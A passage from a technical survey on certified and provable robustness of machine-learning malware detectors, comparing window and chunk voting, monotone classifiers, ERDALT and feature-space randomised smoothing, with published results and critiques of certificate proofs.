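Disp and IPR change code throughout the file, so the certificate does not cover them, but both succeeded less often against DRSM than against MalConv. Saha and colleagues suggest that splitting the file spreads the changes across many windows and weakens their effect on each vote.

Overwriting the DOS header changed the verdict on 41.5% of the sampled malware. The header lies within the first of the eight windows, so the attack can change only one vote. Because ties count as malicious, one vote can change the verdict only if the original vote was four to four. At least 41.5% of the sampled malware was therefore detected on a tie. Windows full of padding may partly explain these ties.

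Extending the DOS header is the most successful attack on the eight-window detector. Saha and colleagues include it in their threat model because the new bytes are contiguous. However, the added bytes shift the rest of the file, so the window certificate does not strictly apply.

The GAMMA result is weak evidence, since this version of the attack succeeded on only 24% of files against undefended MalConv. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it succeeded on 76% and 99%. The 24-window detector is almost totally resistant, but it misclassifies about one file in ten without any attack.

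### Smaller chunks, and content inserted into the file

*Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) certifies a similar vote against overwritten and appended blocks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) extends the certificate to content inserted inside the file.

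Their pieces, which they call chunks, are 512 to 4,096 bytes long, much shorter than DRSM's windows. Longer files have more chunks, and a single base classifier handles them all. It is trained on one randomly placed chunk from each program, given the whole program's label.

The same rule applies to an overwritten block. A file of 100,000 bytes has 196 chunks of 512 bytes, and a 10,000-byte block overlaps at most 21 of them, so a malicious verdict needs a margin of 42 votes to be certified, or 119 to 77. If the attacker alters several separate blocks, Δ is the sum of their individual values. Each additional block, however short, therefore adds at least two chunks to Δ.

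To handle insertions, the detector first pads the headers and each section with zeros to a whole number of chunks. If an attacker then adds content at the end of a section, or in a new section, the chunks in all other sections stay unchanged. Padding does not help if the attacker inserts bytes in the middle of a section. A new section also needs an entry in the file's headers, so adding one strictly alters the file in two places.

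An insertion needs a smaller margin than an overwrite of the same size because it mostly adds new votes without changing existing ones. Gibert and colleagues require a margin of Δ instead of 2Δ, but Δ is sometimes one vote too few. For example, a 15-byte file split into 10-byte chunks has two chunks. If both look malicious, the rule certifies the file against appending 6 bytes, for which Δ = 2. But those bytes alter the half-filled second chunk and create a third, so the vote could become two to one for benign. A margin of Δ + 1 corrects this and should make little difference to files with hundreds of chunks.

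Gibert and colleagues tested the method on BODMAS, a dataset of programs from 2019 and 2020. They kept 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious files of no more than one megabyte. They trained on the older files and tested on the newest. With 512-byte chunks, MalConv's clean accuracy fell from 96.96% to 96.06%. Its certified accuracy was as follows.

| Size of the change, as a share of the file | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
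|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A perfect base classifier would produce the same zeros, because the margin for a file with N chunks cannot exceed N. Certifying a file against an attacker who overwrites half of it requires a margin of about N + 2, and certifying it against one who inserts as much content as it already contains requires about N + 1.

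Fewer files can generally be certified with longer chunks, because small programs then have very few votes. Gibert and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-byte program split into 4,096-byte chunks, which has only three votes, so a block that overlaps two chunks can change the verdict. At a 40% overwrite, MalConv's certified accuracy is 49.1% with 4,096-byte chunks and 62.5% with 512-byte chunks.

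Certifying a file against a 40% overwrite requires about 90% of its chunks to be classified correctly. More than 60% of the test files meet this requirement with chunks of only 512 bytes, which is surprisingly high because malicious programs usually contain plenty of ordinary library code and resources. The classifier may be recognising traces of how the malware in this dataset was built or compressed. If so, accuracy could be lower on malware from other sources.

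### Results against attacks, and very large insertions

Gibert and colleagues also attacked the detectors with 500 malicious files, using a genetic algorithm that adjusts the added bytes according to the detector's scores. The last column gives the share of files for which the certificate guarantees detection.

| Attack | Plain MalConv detects | Chunk vote detects | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 96.8% | n/a |
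| Append and fill unused space, 10,000 bytes | 85.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Insert 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Add ten benign sections (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Extend the gaps between sections | 22.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All of these together | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

Another network, MalConvGCT, detected 93.8% of the GAMMA files without any defence and 93.0% with 2,048-byte chunks.

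Gibert and colleagues report that chunk voting also outperformed random deletion in these tests, but the comparison is probably unfair to deletion. They give the probability of deleting a byte as 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted 97% of bytes in their attack tests. At 3%, the deletion certificate cannot cover even one edited byte. The running times suggest that 3% is not a misprint, since classifying the copies with bytes deleted took almost as long as classifying full-length ones.

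An attacker can usually double a program's size by adding content that never runs. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this as a key vulnerability. In their test, the detection rate fell sharply once the added benign content was as large as the original file.

Ponte and colleagues, who include Gibert, later tested several versions of chunk voting in the same benchmark as deletion. Their attacks could inject megabytes of content. On their robustness score, MalConv fell from 0.18 to 0.11 with voting over either fixed 32,768-byte chunks or a fixed number of partitions. The strongest raw-byte network, BBDnn, fell from 0.79 to 0.58 with fixed chunks and to 0.52 with fixed partitions. Two networks that had scored below 0.1 improved, but neither rose above 0.2. Ponte and colleagues suggest that injected benign code fills enough chunks to outvote the malicious ones. As with deletion, they tested only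 files optimised against other models.

Chunk voting also reduced MalConv's F1 score on unaltered files from 0.99 to 0.94, a larger loss than random deletion caused, but it was much faster. The fixed-chunk and fixed-partition versions were the fastest detectors in the benchmark, taking about 0.01 seconds per file without a graphics processor, judging by their speed scores. Gibert and colleagues measured 0.054 seconds for their version, compared with 0.013 for plain MalConv and 0.27 for a vote over 20 randomly altered copies.

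Choosing the chunks differently has not solved the problem of large insertions. Gibert Llauradó, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, tried two ways of placing chunks, at random and side by side. When Ponte and colleagues applied these to MalConv, the resulting detectors scored 0.11 and 0.12 for robustness and ran more slowly than the fixed-chunk version.

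Lee's second detector, PCM, adapts *PatchCleanser* (2022), an image defence that masks parts of the picture in two rounds. A mask that hides the whole patch removes all of the attacker's content but leaves most of the picture for the classifier to use. PCM masks a program's bytes in the same way, so each prediction can use much more of the file than a single window. Lee found that PCM was less accurate than DRSM2 but could certify blocks too large for DRSM2.

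### Comparing these certificates with byte deletion

The certified accuracies for deletion, windows and chunks concern different attackers, measure the change in different units and come from different test files.

| Method | Changes covered | Certified accuracy | Certainty for each file | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, p = 99.5% | Any 128 insertions, deletions or substitutions, anywhere | 91% | 95% confidence | Sleipnir2 |
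| DRSM, 24 windows | One overwritten or appended block of about 80,000 bytes | 54% | Exact | PACE |
| 512-byte chunks | One overwritten block, 10% of the file | 93.5% | Exact | BODMAS, up to 1 MB |

DRSM's 54% is for a block more than 600 times as long as the edits covered by deletion's 91%, but the block has to be in one piece. The lower percentage therefore does not make DRSM a weaker defence than deletion. The chunk figure is a percentage of the file, so it covers 100,000 bytes of a one-million-byte program but only 1,000 bytes of a 10,000-byte one.

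Small chunks can give better protection than deletion against scattered edits if the attacker only substitutes bytes. A one-million-byte program has 1,954 chunks of 512 bytes. If four fifths of them vote malicious, the attacker has to change bytes in at least 588 different chunks to alter the verdict, whereas deletion at p = 99.5% can never certify more than 138 edits. Deletion does better against insertions, because one inserted byte can change most of the chunks in a long section but counts as a single edit for deletion.

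## Detectors that only added evidence of malice can move

Voting certificates stop holding once an attacker adds enough content, and it is easy to add content that never runs. A monotone detector avoids this problem because added content can raise its score but never lower it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built one for Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*.

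### The guarantee

Let φ(P) be the list of features extracted from a program P. A detector gives this list a score f and flags the program if the score is at least τ. Suppose it flags P, and the attacker turns P into P′.

1. None of the attacker's changes lowers a feature, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every position.
2. The score never falls when a feature rises, so f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, and the detector also flags P′.

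Unlike a certified radius, which covers every kind of edit up to some size, this guarantee covers edits of any size, but only the kinds that cannot lower a feature. It needs no calculation for each file, so it also holds for malware nobody has seen yet, as long as the detector catches the unaltered version. It protects only the verdict "malicious", so an attacker could still get a harmless program flagged.

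A hypothetical detector gives a file two points for each imported function that can alter another program's memory, three points if the file lacks a trusted signature, and one point for every 10% of the file that looks random. It flags any file with at least 11 points.

| Version of the malware | Imports | Signature | Random-looking share | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 (4 points) | missing (3) | 60% (6) | 13 | malicious |
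| Three more such imports | 5 (10 points) | missing (3) | 60% (6) | 19 | malicious |
| Original, doubled in size with plain text | 2 (4 points) | missing (3) | 30% (3) | 10 | benign |

The score is monotone in all three features, but the attacker can lower the third, the share of random-looking bytes, by adding text. Counting those bytes instead would fix this, since added text leaves the count unchanged. But a large, harmless program full of compressed pictures would then get many points.

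### Finding features that only rise

Incer and colleagues reviewed 13 categories of features that an earlier detector had drawn from the file and a sandbox run, and kept all or part of eight. They dropped features that an attacker can easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

Incer and colleagues rewrote other features to make them monotone. An attacker can strip a trusted signature from a program but can hardly obtain one for malware, so they set the signature feature to 1 when the signature is missing. An attacker can also load a library while the program runs instead of listing it in the file, which lowers one feature and raises another. They merged these two features into one that stays the same after this change.

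Some of these choices depend on how much a change would disrupt the malware. An attacker can remove a file access, but Incer and colleagues judged that this would often stop the malware from working properly. The guarantee assumes that attackers won't accept that disruption. Microsoft likewise cautions that an attacker can evade a monotonic model by removing malicious features.

The researchers used 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained the monotone detector and an ordinary one on older scans and tested both on newer ones. The ordinary detector, which used all the features, caught 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone detector caught 61.9% at 1.0%. This 13-point loss includes the effects of both dropping features and the monotone constraint.

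They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. With stricter thresholds, the pair caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and the guarantee covers those files. An attacker might still hide the 17% that only the other detector caught. Using the pair seems better than using the monotone detector alone, unless most malware authors are actively trying to evade detection.

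Monotone detection also suits running programs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models that score a program from its execution log. The score never falls as lines are added, so harmless-looking activity can't cancel out earlier suspicious activity.

### MalConv with non-negative weights

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues applied the idea to raw bytes. They trained MalConv in the usual way but reset any negative weight to zero after each training step. The resulting network classifies a file as benign unless it finds enough evidence of malice. In their test on 1,000 malicious files, appending an optimised section let 95.4% of the files evade ordinary MalConv and 0.6% evade the non-negative version.

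In theory, no attack that only adds bytes should have succeeded. But MalConv fills the unused part of its input with a special padding value, and both versions had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious, probably because malware in the training set was smaller on average than benign software. An attacker's appended section replaced some of this padding, so adding bytes lowered a feature's value. Random bytes worked as well as optimised ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding's learned vector to zero.

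Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.4%. On newer programs, Saha and colleagues later measured 98.61% for ordinary MalConv and 88.36% for the non-negative version.

The loss arises because the detector can't use evidence that a file is harmless. Suppose a harmless installer has every suspicious feature of a piece of malware, plus a lot of ordinary content. An ordinary detector can use that content to tell them apart. A monotone detector must score the installer at least as high as the malware, so it has to flag both or miss the malware. In Fleshman and colleagues' test, most of the loss was missed malware. The share of malware caught fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while the share of alarms that were correct barely changed.

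Non-negative MalConv is now mainly of historical interest, because it also failed against later attacks. In tests by Saha and colleagues, appending bytes fooled it on 23.5% of files, compared with 82.5% for ordinary MalConv, but editing header fields fooled it on 58.5%, compared with 26.5% for ordinary MalConv. Non-negative weights can make the score monotone in what the network's filters detect, but not in the bytes, so overwriting a byte can still lower the score. Appending bytes should never fool a monotone detector, and the padding flaw might explain some of the cases where it fooled this one.

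Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, cite three other studies that found non-negative MalConv vulnerable to appended content. *Mal2GCN* applies non-negative weights to a graph of which functions in a program call which others. Non-negative weights alone are not enough here either, because the basic design averages over all the functions, so adding functions with nothing suspicious in them lowers the average.

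### Every robust detector has a monotone form

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines robustness in terms of the transformations available to the attacker. Let M be the set of these transformations, and write P ≤_M P′ if some sequence of them turns P into P′. Some programs can be turned into each other, and for some pairs neither direction is possible. A detector is robust against M if no sequence of transformations in M turns a program it flags into one it passes.

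Their certifiable design feeds features that no transformation in M can lower into a monotone classifier, so the two-line proof above applies. They chose 40 features by hand, assuming an attacker who lacks the malware's source code, such as someone who rents the malware. These features include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and whether someone has removed the signature.

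The proof depends on that list being correct. Packing, which compresses a program and unpacks it when it runs, is a difficult case because it doesn't require source code and usually hides most of the imported functions, which would lower one of the 40 features.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse: every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier working on suitably processed features. In symbols, there are functions g and h such that

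f ∘ φ = (f ∘ h) ∘ (g ∘ φ),

where ∘ means applying the right-hand function first, and f ∘ h is monotone. The proof ranks all feature lists by the score that f gives them. The function g replaces a feature list with its rank, and h turns the rank back into some feature list with the same score. A higher rank means a higher score, so f ∘ h is monotone.

This equation holds even for a detector that isn't robust, since g could be the detector's own score. Robustness matters because it stops the attacker from lowering g's output. The published proof has a small gap, because it assumes that the attacker can't lower a robust detector's score at all, while the definition only requires that the attacker can't push the score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the score could still fall from 0.9 to 0.8. Letting g output only the verdict, 0 or 1, closes the gap.

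The theorem means that designers lose nothing by considering only monotone classifiers, provided they can find the right features. It doesn't help them find those features, because the construction of g starts from a detector that is already robust.

### ERDALT

ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation) is designed to learn g from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the function CreateFile with an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so neither count is safe to use on its own, but their sum doesn't change.

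The method records each attack's effect as a perturbation vector, the features after the change minus the features before it. Here the vector is −1 for CreateFile, +1 for CreateFileEx and 0 elsewhere. A linear layer combines the original features into new ones, and a monotone network classifies the result. Training penalises classification errors and any negative value that the linear layer outputs for a perturbation vector. A third penalty discourages unnecessary mixing of features in the linear layer.

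The detector is robust if the layer L has no negative output for any possible perturbation vector. A sequence of changes with vectors δ₁, …, δₙ alters the layer's output by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ), which is never negative, so the monotone network's score can't fall.

Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust because the training examples may not include every transformation. The proof also assumes a finite number of perturbation vectors and that training removes every negative output. The first assumption looks doubtful for EMBER features because some of them are shares of the file's bytes, and appending the same text changes those shares more in a small file than in a large one.

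### What the experiments measured

Gimenez and colleagues trained on 12,000 malicious programs from 120 families and 12,000 benign ones. They tested detection on 55,000 malicious programs from 550 families and 4,611 benign ones. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks could only query the detector. The defences that learn from attacks had 1,033 examples.

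The detection measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. The "resisted" column shows the share of files that no attack disguised.

| Features | Detector | AUC | Resisted | Proof of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hand-picked | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | None |
| 40 hand-picked | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | None |
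| 40 hand-picked | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | For the assumed attacker |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | None |
| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | None |
| EMBER | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | None |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% | Conditional |
| EMBER, minus features that attacks lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% | None |
| EMBER, minus features that attacks lowered | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% | For the recorded changes |

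The certifiable detector has a guarantee but detects malware poorly. With the same 40 features, making the trees monotone reduced AUC by 16 points and raised measured resistance by only one point. AUC averages over all false positive rates, so it doesn't show how much malware any of these detectors would catch at the low false positive rates that antivirus products need.

On unmodified EMBER features, the monotone trees resisted slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary ones. As in the three-feature example, the constraint does not help if the attacker can lower the features.

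ERDALT clearly improved on an ordinary neural network, and it needed both parts. With the linear layer alone, the network resisted attacks on 91.0% of files, and with the monotone constraint alone, on 71.5%. But a simpler method, deleting every feature whose value fell in any example attack and training a random forest on the rest, gave a higher AUC than ERDALT and resisted attacks on 100% of files. Adversarial training, which adds attacked files to the training set, resisted attacks on about 95% of files and reached an AUC of 97.6% with tree-based detectors.

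The 100% figures do not prove robustness by themselves. With only 200 files tested, the same attacks could still succeed on up to about 1.5% of files, at 95% confidence, and stronger attacks could succeed on more.

### Training for a property and then checking it

A detector can also learn to resist deletions, which the monotone guarantee doesn't cover. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this for malicious PDFs in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. A PDF is a tree of objects, and their detector uses 3,514 yes-or-no features that record which paths the tree contains. They assumed an attacker could alter only a limited number of the tree's main branches, but could change those branches by any amount.

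The check replaces every feature the attacker could alter with the range from 0 to 1 and calculates limits on the network's output. If every output within these limits is classified as malicious, no such change can make the detector miss the file. Training minimises the worst-case error within these limits together with the ordinary error. The table shows the share of malicious test files proven to stay detected under each change.

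| Detector | False positive rate | One branch deleted | Two branches deleted | One branch inserted | Any insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained for one deletion and one insertion | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Trained for those and any insertions | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

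The monotone detector withstands almost all insertions but has almost no defence against deletions. Chen and colleagues exploited this by moving the malicious code from one branch of the document tree to another, which combines a deletion with an insertion. Together with other deletions, this fooled the monotone detector on every file they attacked, with at most ten feature changes. They also attacked the network trained for one deletion and one insertion, by repeatedly mutating malicious PDFs and checking that they still worked. Fooling it took at least 159 feature changes, although its proofs cover only small changes to the tree.

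These proofs are still calculated file by file. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) instead verifies properties that, like a monotone guarantee, hold for every possible input. The classifier is a set of rules that each add to or subtract from a score. A solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property. If it finds one, training adjusts the rules to remove the violation, and the solver searches again. The property is proved when the solver establishes that no such pair exists.

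For example, one of their classifiers detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. More background threads should make a site look more suspicious, but an early version gave a site with three threads a lower score than an otherwise identical site with one. The solver found this pair, and retraining corrected the rules.

The method can also handle features that an attacker can move in either direction. Under the "high confidence" property, if the classifier labels an input malicious with at least 98% confidence, changing an easily manipulated feature to any value can't make the verdict benign. Such a feature can still help decide close cases, whereas Incer and colleagues had to discard it.

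On the mining websites, enforcing four properties together kept detection at 100% but raised false positives from 0.3% to 3.2%. For Twitter spam accounts, enforcing five properties lowered detection from 87.0% to 81.6%, with false positives almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not test Windows malware, and their largest problem had 25 features, about a hundredth as many as EMBER. Training on that 25-feature problem typically took three days, compared with a minute for an ordinary classifier, and the procedure isn't guaranteed to find a classifier that satisfies the properties.

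## Certificates on extracted features

Many detectors classify a list of features instead of raw bytes. A certificate for such a detector covers changes to the feature vector up to a fixed limit, so to tell which file edits it covers, one must first work out how each edit changes the features.

### What one edit does to the vector

Anderson and Roth list the features of a sample program that is 33,334 bytes long and contains 3,818 zero bytes. Suppose an attacker appends 10,000 more zero bytes, which normally leaves a program working. The file-size feature rises by 10,000. EMBER records byte counts as shares of the file, so the share of zero bytes rises from 0.11 to 0.32, and each other byte value's share falls by 23%.

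In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) found that attacks that pad Windows malware in this way changed three feature groups: the byte histogram, the byte-entropy histogram and the section information. Padding must also change the file size, which they leave out. The three groups have 256, 256 and 255 numbers, according to *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025), so padding alone can affect nearly a third of the vector.

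The features also have very different scales. The sample program's timestamp is 1,365,446,976 seconds, while the average byte share is 1/256, or about 0.004. Replacing every byte could move the histogram by at most 1.41 in Euclidean distance, which is less than the effect of changing the timestamp by two seconds. Developers often standardise features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but Erdemir and colleagues point out that the features' ranges can still differ.

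Some feature vectors match no program, such as one whose byte shares add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Others match several, because different imported functions can hash into the same slot. An attacker therefore can't simply choose a vector and build the matching program, as Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Changing one feature usually changes others, which they call side-effect features. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) still describes features and real programs as "well apart".

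Pierazzi and colleagues encountered these side effects when they cut working code out of benign Android apps and inserted it into malicious ones. Code containing one benign-looking feature brought other features with it, and they discarded any piece whose extra features made the app look more malicious overall. They still disguised every malicious app on which their tools ran without errors, taking a few minutes per app on average.

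They also prove that an attack on a real file can succeed only if the classifier mislabels the resulting feature vector. A valid feature certificate therefore covers every real file whose vector lies within the radius. It also covers many vectors that no real file could produce, which may make the radius smaller than it needs to be. But the radius doesn't measure the attacker's effort, since a single easy edit can move the vector a long way.

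### Giving each feature its own scale

One remedy is to divide each feature's change by a scale chosen for that feature. If δᵢ is the change in feature i and sᵢ is its scale, the certificate covers changes for which

√(Σ (δᵢ/sᵢ)²) < R.

With file size scaled by 10,000 and the share of zero bytes by 0.2, the padding in the example counts as a change of about 1 in each feature. Erdemir and colleagues use this kind of weighting, as well as a version that accounts for correlations between features. To certify a detector of Twitter spam accounts, they matched the random noise to the spread and correlations of features in legitimate accounts. This raised the share of certified samples from 61.8% to 90.1%. The two certificates allow changes of the same average size but in different directions, so the second does not cover every change that the first does.

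They trained a malware detector on altered feature vectors, but did not certify it, and attacked it with 1,000 padded files optimised against an ordinary network. Of these files, 832 fooled the ordinary network. Training with equal limits on changes to every feature cut this to 152 at best, and altering only the three feature groups that padding affects cut it to 25. It clearly helps to know which features an attacker can change, but the result applies only to attacks that change those features.

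### Smoothing EMBER features

Giri and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to EMBER's 2,381 features. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the features into groups of about 50 related features, which gives about 48 groups.
2. Make a copy of the vector and set a random 20% of the groups to zero.
3. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups.
4. Classify 50 such copies with an ensemble of decision trees and take the majority verdict.
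5. Calculate a lower bound on the vote share, p_low, with 99.9% confidence, and convert it into a radius with the Gaussian formula, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_low).

The description of their experiments gives different settings, with 10% of groups zeroed and σ = 0.15.

The lower bound comes from an approximate formula, the Wilson score interval. If all 50 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.84 and the radius is 0.30, which matches the largest radii plotted in the paper. With 4,000 unanimous copies, the same calculation would give a radius of 0.85.

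Giri and colleagues do not describe rescaling the features. Without rescaling, a radius of 0.30 does not cover appending a single byte, because that changes the file size by 1. Noise of 0.3 would be about 75 times the average byte value's share of a file, but negligible next to a timestamp.

### Results on rewritten malware

Giri and colleagues used 26,452 malicious programs from VirusShare, along with benign ones from Windows, GitHub and a public dataset. They held back a fifth of the files for testing. Clean accuracy was 99.75% without smoothing and 99.81% with it. They then rewrote the malicious test files with a metamorphic engine, PyMetaEngine, and measured recall, the share of malware caught. In the last four tests they also added synthetic noise to a growing share of the feature groups.

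| Malicious test files | Recall without smoothing | Recall with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.77% | 99.87% |
| Rewritten | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, 10% noise | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, 20% noise | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| Rewritten, 30% noise | 87.92% | 99.70% |
| Rewritten, 40% noise | 84.14% | 99.60% |

Rewriting alone did not hurt the undefended detector, whose recall was slightly higher on the rewritten files than on the originals. The smoothed detector's advantage on the rewritten files was 0.06 percentage points, or about three programs. Giri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rewriting significantly degrades ordinary detectors. The degradation in their results comes from the synthetic noise, which they added to feature vectors rather than to programs, so an attacker may not be able to produce the resulting vectors.

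The noise test also favours the smoothed detector, because its training included similar noise. Only malicious training files received noisy copies, so the detector could have learned to treat noise as a sign of malware. In a separate noise test that included benign files, at least 99% of its alarms were correct. If those benign files also received noise, this result suggests that the detector did not learn to treat noise that way.

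Giri and colleagues report that most rewritten programs were more than 99% similar to the originals, measured by the angle between the feature vectors. If the features were not rescaled, this measure is uninformative, because the timestamp is so much larger than the other features that almost any two programs with ordinary timestamps would look nearly identical.

They repeated the experiment with MalConv, adding noise to the learned vectors that represent bytes. Accuracy on uncorrupted files fell from 98.70% to 98.33%. With 40% of each file's bytes corrupted, accuracy was 65.54% for ordinary MalConv and 94.76% for the smoothed version. Ordinary MalConv still detected all the malware in that test (100% recall), so its errors were all false alarms.

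### Why the radius is not proved

The Gaussian formula requires independent noise of equal strength on every feature, which Giri and colleagues' copies don't have. A feature's group is kept in 80% of copies, and in 90% of those the feature gets no noise, so it keeps its exact value in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of copies. The counterexample below, which is not in their paper, uses this to show that the formula can fail.

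Suppose a decision tree checks one feature and classifies a file as benign if the value is above 1.0005 and as malicious otherwise. If a malicious file has a value of 1.000, an attacker can evade the tree by raising it to 1.001.

| The feature in a random copy | Share of copies | Verdict on original | Verdict on altered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its exact value | 72% | malicious | benign |
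| Becomes zero | 20% | malicious | malicious |
| Receives noise | 8% | half malicious | half malicious |
| **Total malicious vote** | | **96%** | **24%** |

If the detector labels 48 of 50 copies of the original malicious, the formula gives a radius of 0.23, but a change of 0.001 reverses the majority. If the threshold were closer to the original value, an even smaller change would reverse it. If every copy of the feature had received noise and none had been zeroed, the malicious vote on the original would have been only 50.07%, and the formula would have given a radius of 0.0005, the exact distance to the threshold.

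A different formula would not solve the problem, because the votes alone can't prove any radius above zero. Suppose a base classifier calls a copy benign only when one feature has exactly the value the attacker plans to give it. However small the change, this classifier could call every copy of the original malicious and at least 72% of the altered file's copies benign. With 10% of groups zeroed and the same tenth of features receiving noise, the figure would be 81%.

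Zeroing alone does not provide a certificate either. As with byte deletion, the original and altered files share only the copies that have lost every altered part. Zeroing removes a given group from 20% of copies, but a certificate against changes to even one group requires removing that group from more than half. Padding can affect features that fill at least 15 groups, while each copy loses only about 10.

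The paper's claim of a mathematical guarantee against any PyMetaEngine rewrite within the radius is therefore unsupported. The detector may still be hard to fool, because its trees combine many features, but the experiments did not include an attack aimed at the trees' thresholds.

The proof would work if Giri and colleagues added noise to every feature before zeroing any groups. The zeroing would then count as part of the base classifier, which can be any classifier under the Gaussian theorem. They would have to measure accuracy again, since the 99.81% comes from much lighter noise. Luo, Lu and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness of Malware Deep Learning Identification Model Based on Random Smoothing*, warn that noise on all features may produce samples without the malicious function. Losing that function doesn't invalidate the certificate, because nobody runs the noisy copies, but it could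 make them harder to classify.

### Choosing the noise after counting votes

Giri and colleagues also search, for each file, for the largest σ at which the lower bound stays above one half. They present this as a way to find the maximum certified radius, but it can select a σ that gives a much smaller radius. Suppose all 50 copies agree at σ = 0.3 and 36 agree at σ = 1. The lower bound at σ = 1 is about 0.501, so the search selects σ = 1, although the radius falls from 0.30 to 0.004.

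Searching for the largest radius instead would avoid this mistake but leave two others. Each confidence bound has a 0.1% chance of being too high, so testing 20 noise levels and choosing one afterwards could raise the chance of error to 2%. The altered file could also get a different σ from the original, but the Gaussian formula assumes both get the same σ.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows how little the two σ values may differ. For an image of 3,072 numbers with a vote share of 0.9, no certificate is possible against an altered image whose σ is less than 97.3% of the original's. For EMBER's 2,381 features, the paper's inequality puts this threshold at 96.9%. With only 50 random votes at each noise level, two searches for σ on the same file could probably differ by more than that.

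A valid proof can allow σ to vary slowly between inputs, but *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) cites work in which varying σ had quite limited benefit once the certificate was corrected. The simplest solution is to fix σ for all files before collecting votes. Giri and colleagues may have done this for their plotted radii, since the largest radii match σ = 0.3.

### Relating a radius to a file

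For some edits, a valid feature radius can be translated into bytes. Appending m bytes to a file of n bytes moves its byte histogram by at most √2 · m/(n + m). If a detector used only the histogram, a radius of 0.30 would cover appended content up to about 27% of the file's original length. EMBER has 2,125 other features, and the calculation would have to bound their combined change as well.

Changes in extracted features can be easier to relate to changes in the file when the detector works on PDFs. Chen and colleagues' certificates measure changes by branches of the document's object tree, so someone can compare two PDFs and tell whether the certificate covers the difference.

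*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) applies randomised smoothing to PDF malware detection. According to Giri and colleagues, it constrains the smoothing to respect limits on the features and prioritises features using Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The method is intended to cover changes to actual PDFs as well as to feature vectors. That guarantee would hold only if the constraints allowed for every edit an attacker can make, including its side effects.

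## What private training costs a malware detector

Robustness certificates do nothing to protect a detector's training records. DP-SGD does protect them, but its noise tends to make the detector less accurate.

### Whose data is at stake

Much of a detector's training data is public, such as the EMBER dataset. The sensitive data comes mainly from customers, who may send a vendor private documents and in-house software for scanning. Security products also collect telemetry, or records of what happens on a device. *PASTRAL*, by Ji, Erdemir and colleagues, describes one kind, the command lines that run on customers' machines, which often contain credentials, access tokens and file paths. Customers often don't want a provider to train on these command lines or even to read them while investigating an alert. Massidda and colleagues note that telemetry from phones can also include device identifiers.

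Organisations that train a detector together have a similar concern. In federated learning, each one trains on its own files and shares only model updates. *FedP3E* (2025) applies this approach to malware on internet-connected devices. The raw files stay with their owners, but Massidda and colleagues still count leakage through the trained model as a risk for every federated detector they compare.

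Malware authors may want the same information. An author who can tell that a detector was trained on a new piece of malware learns that defenders have probably captured it.

### How DP-SGD limits one record's influence

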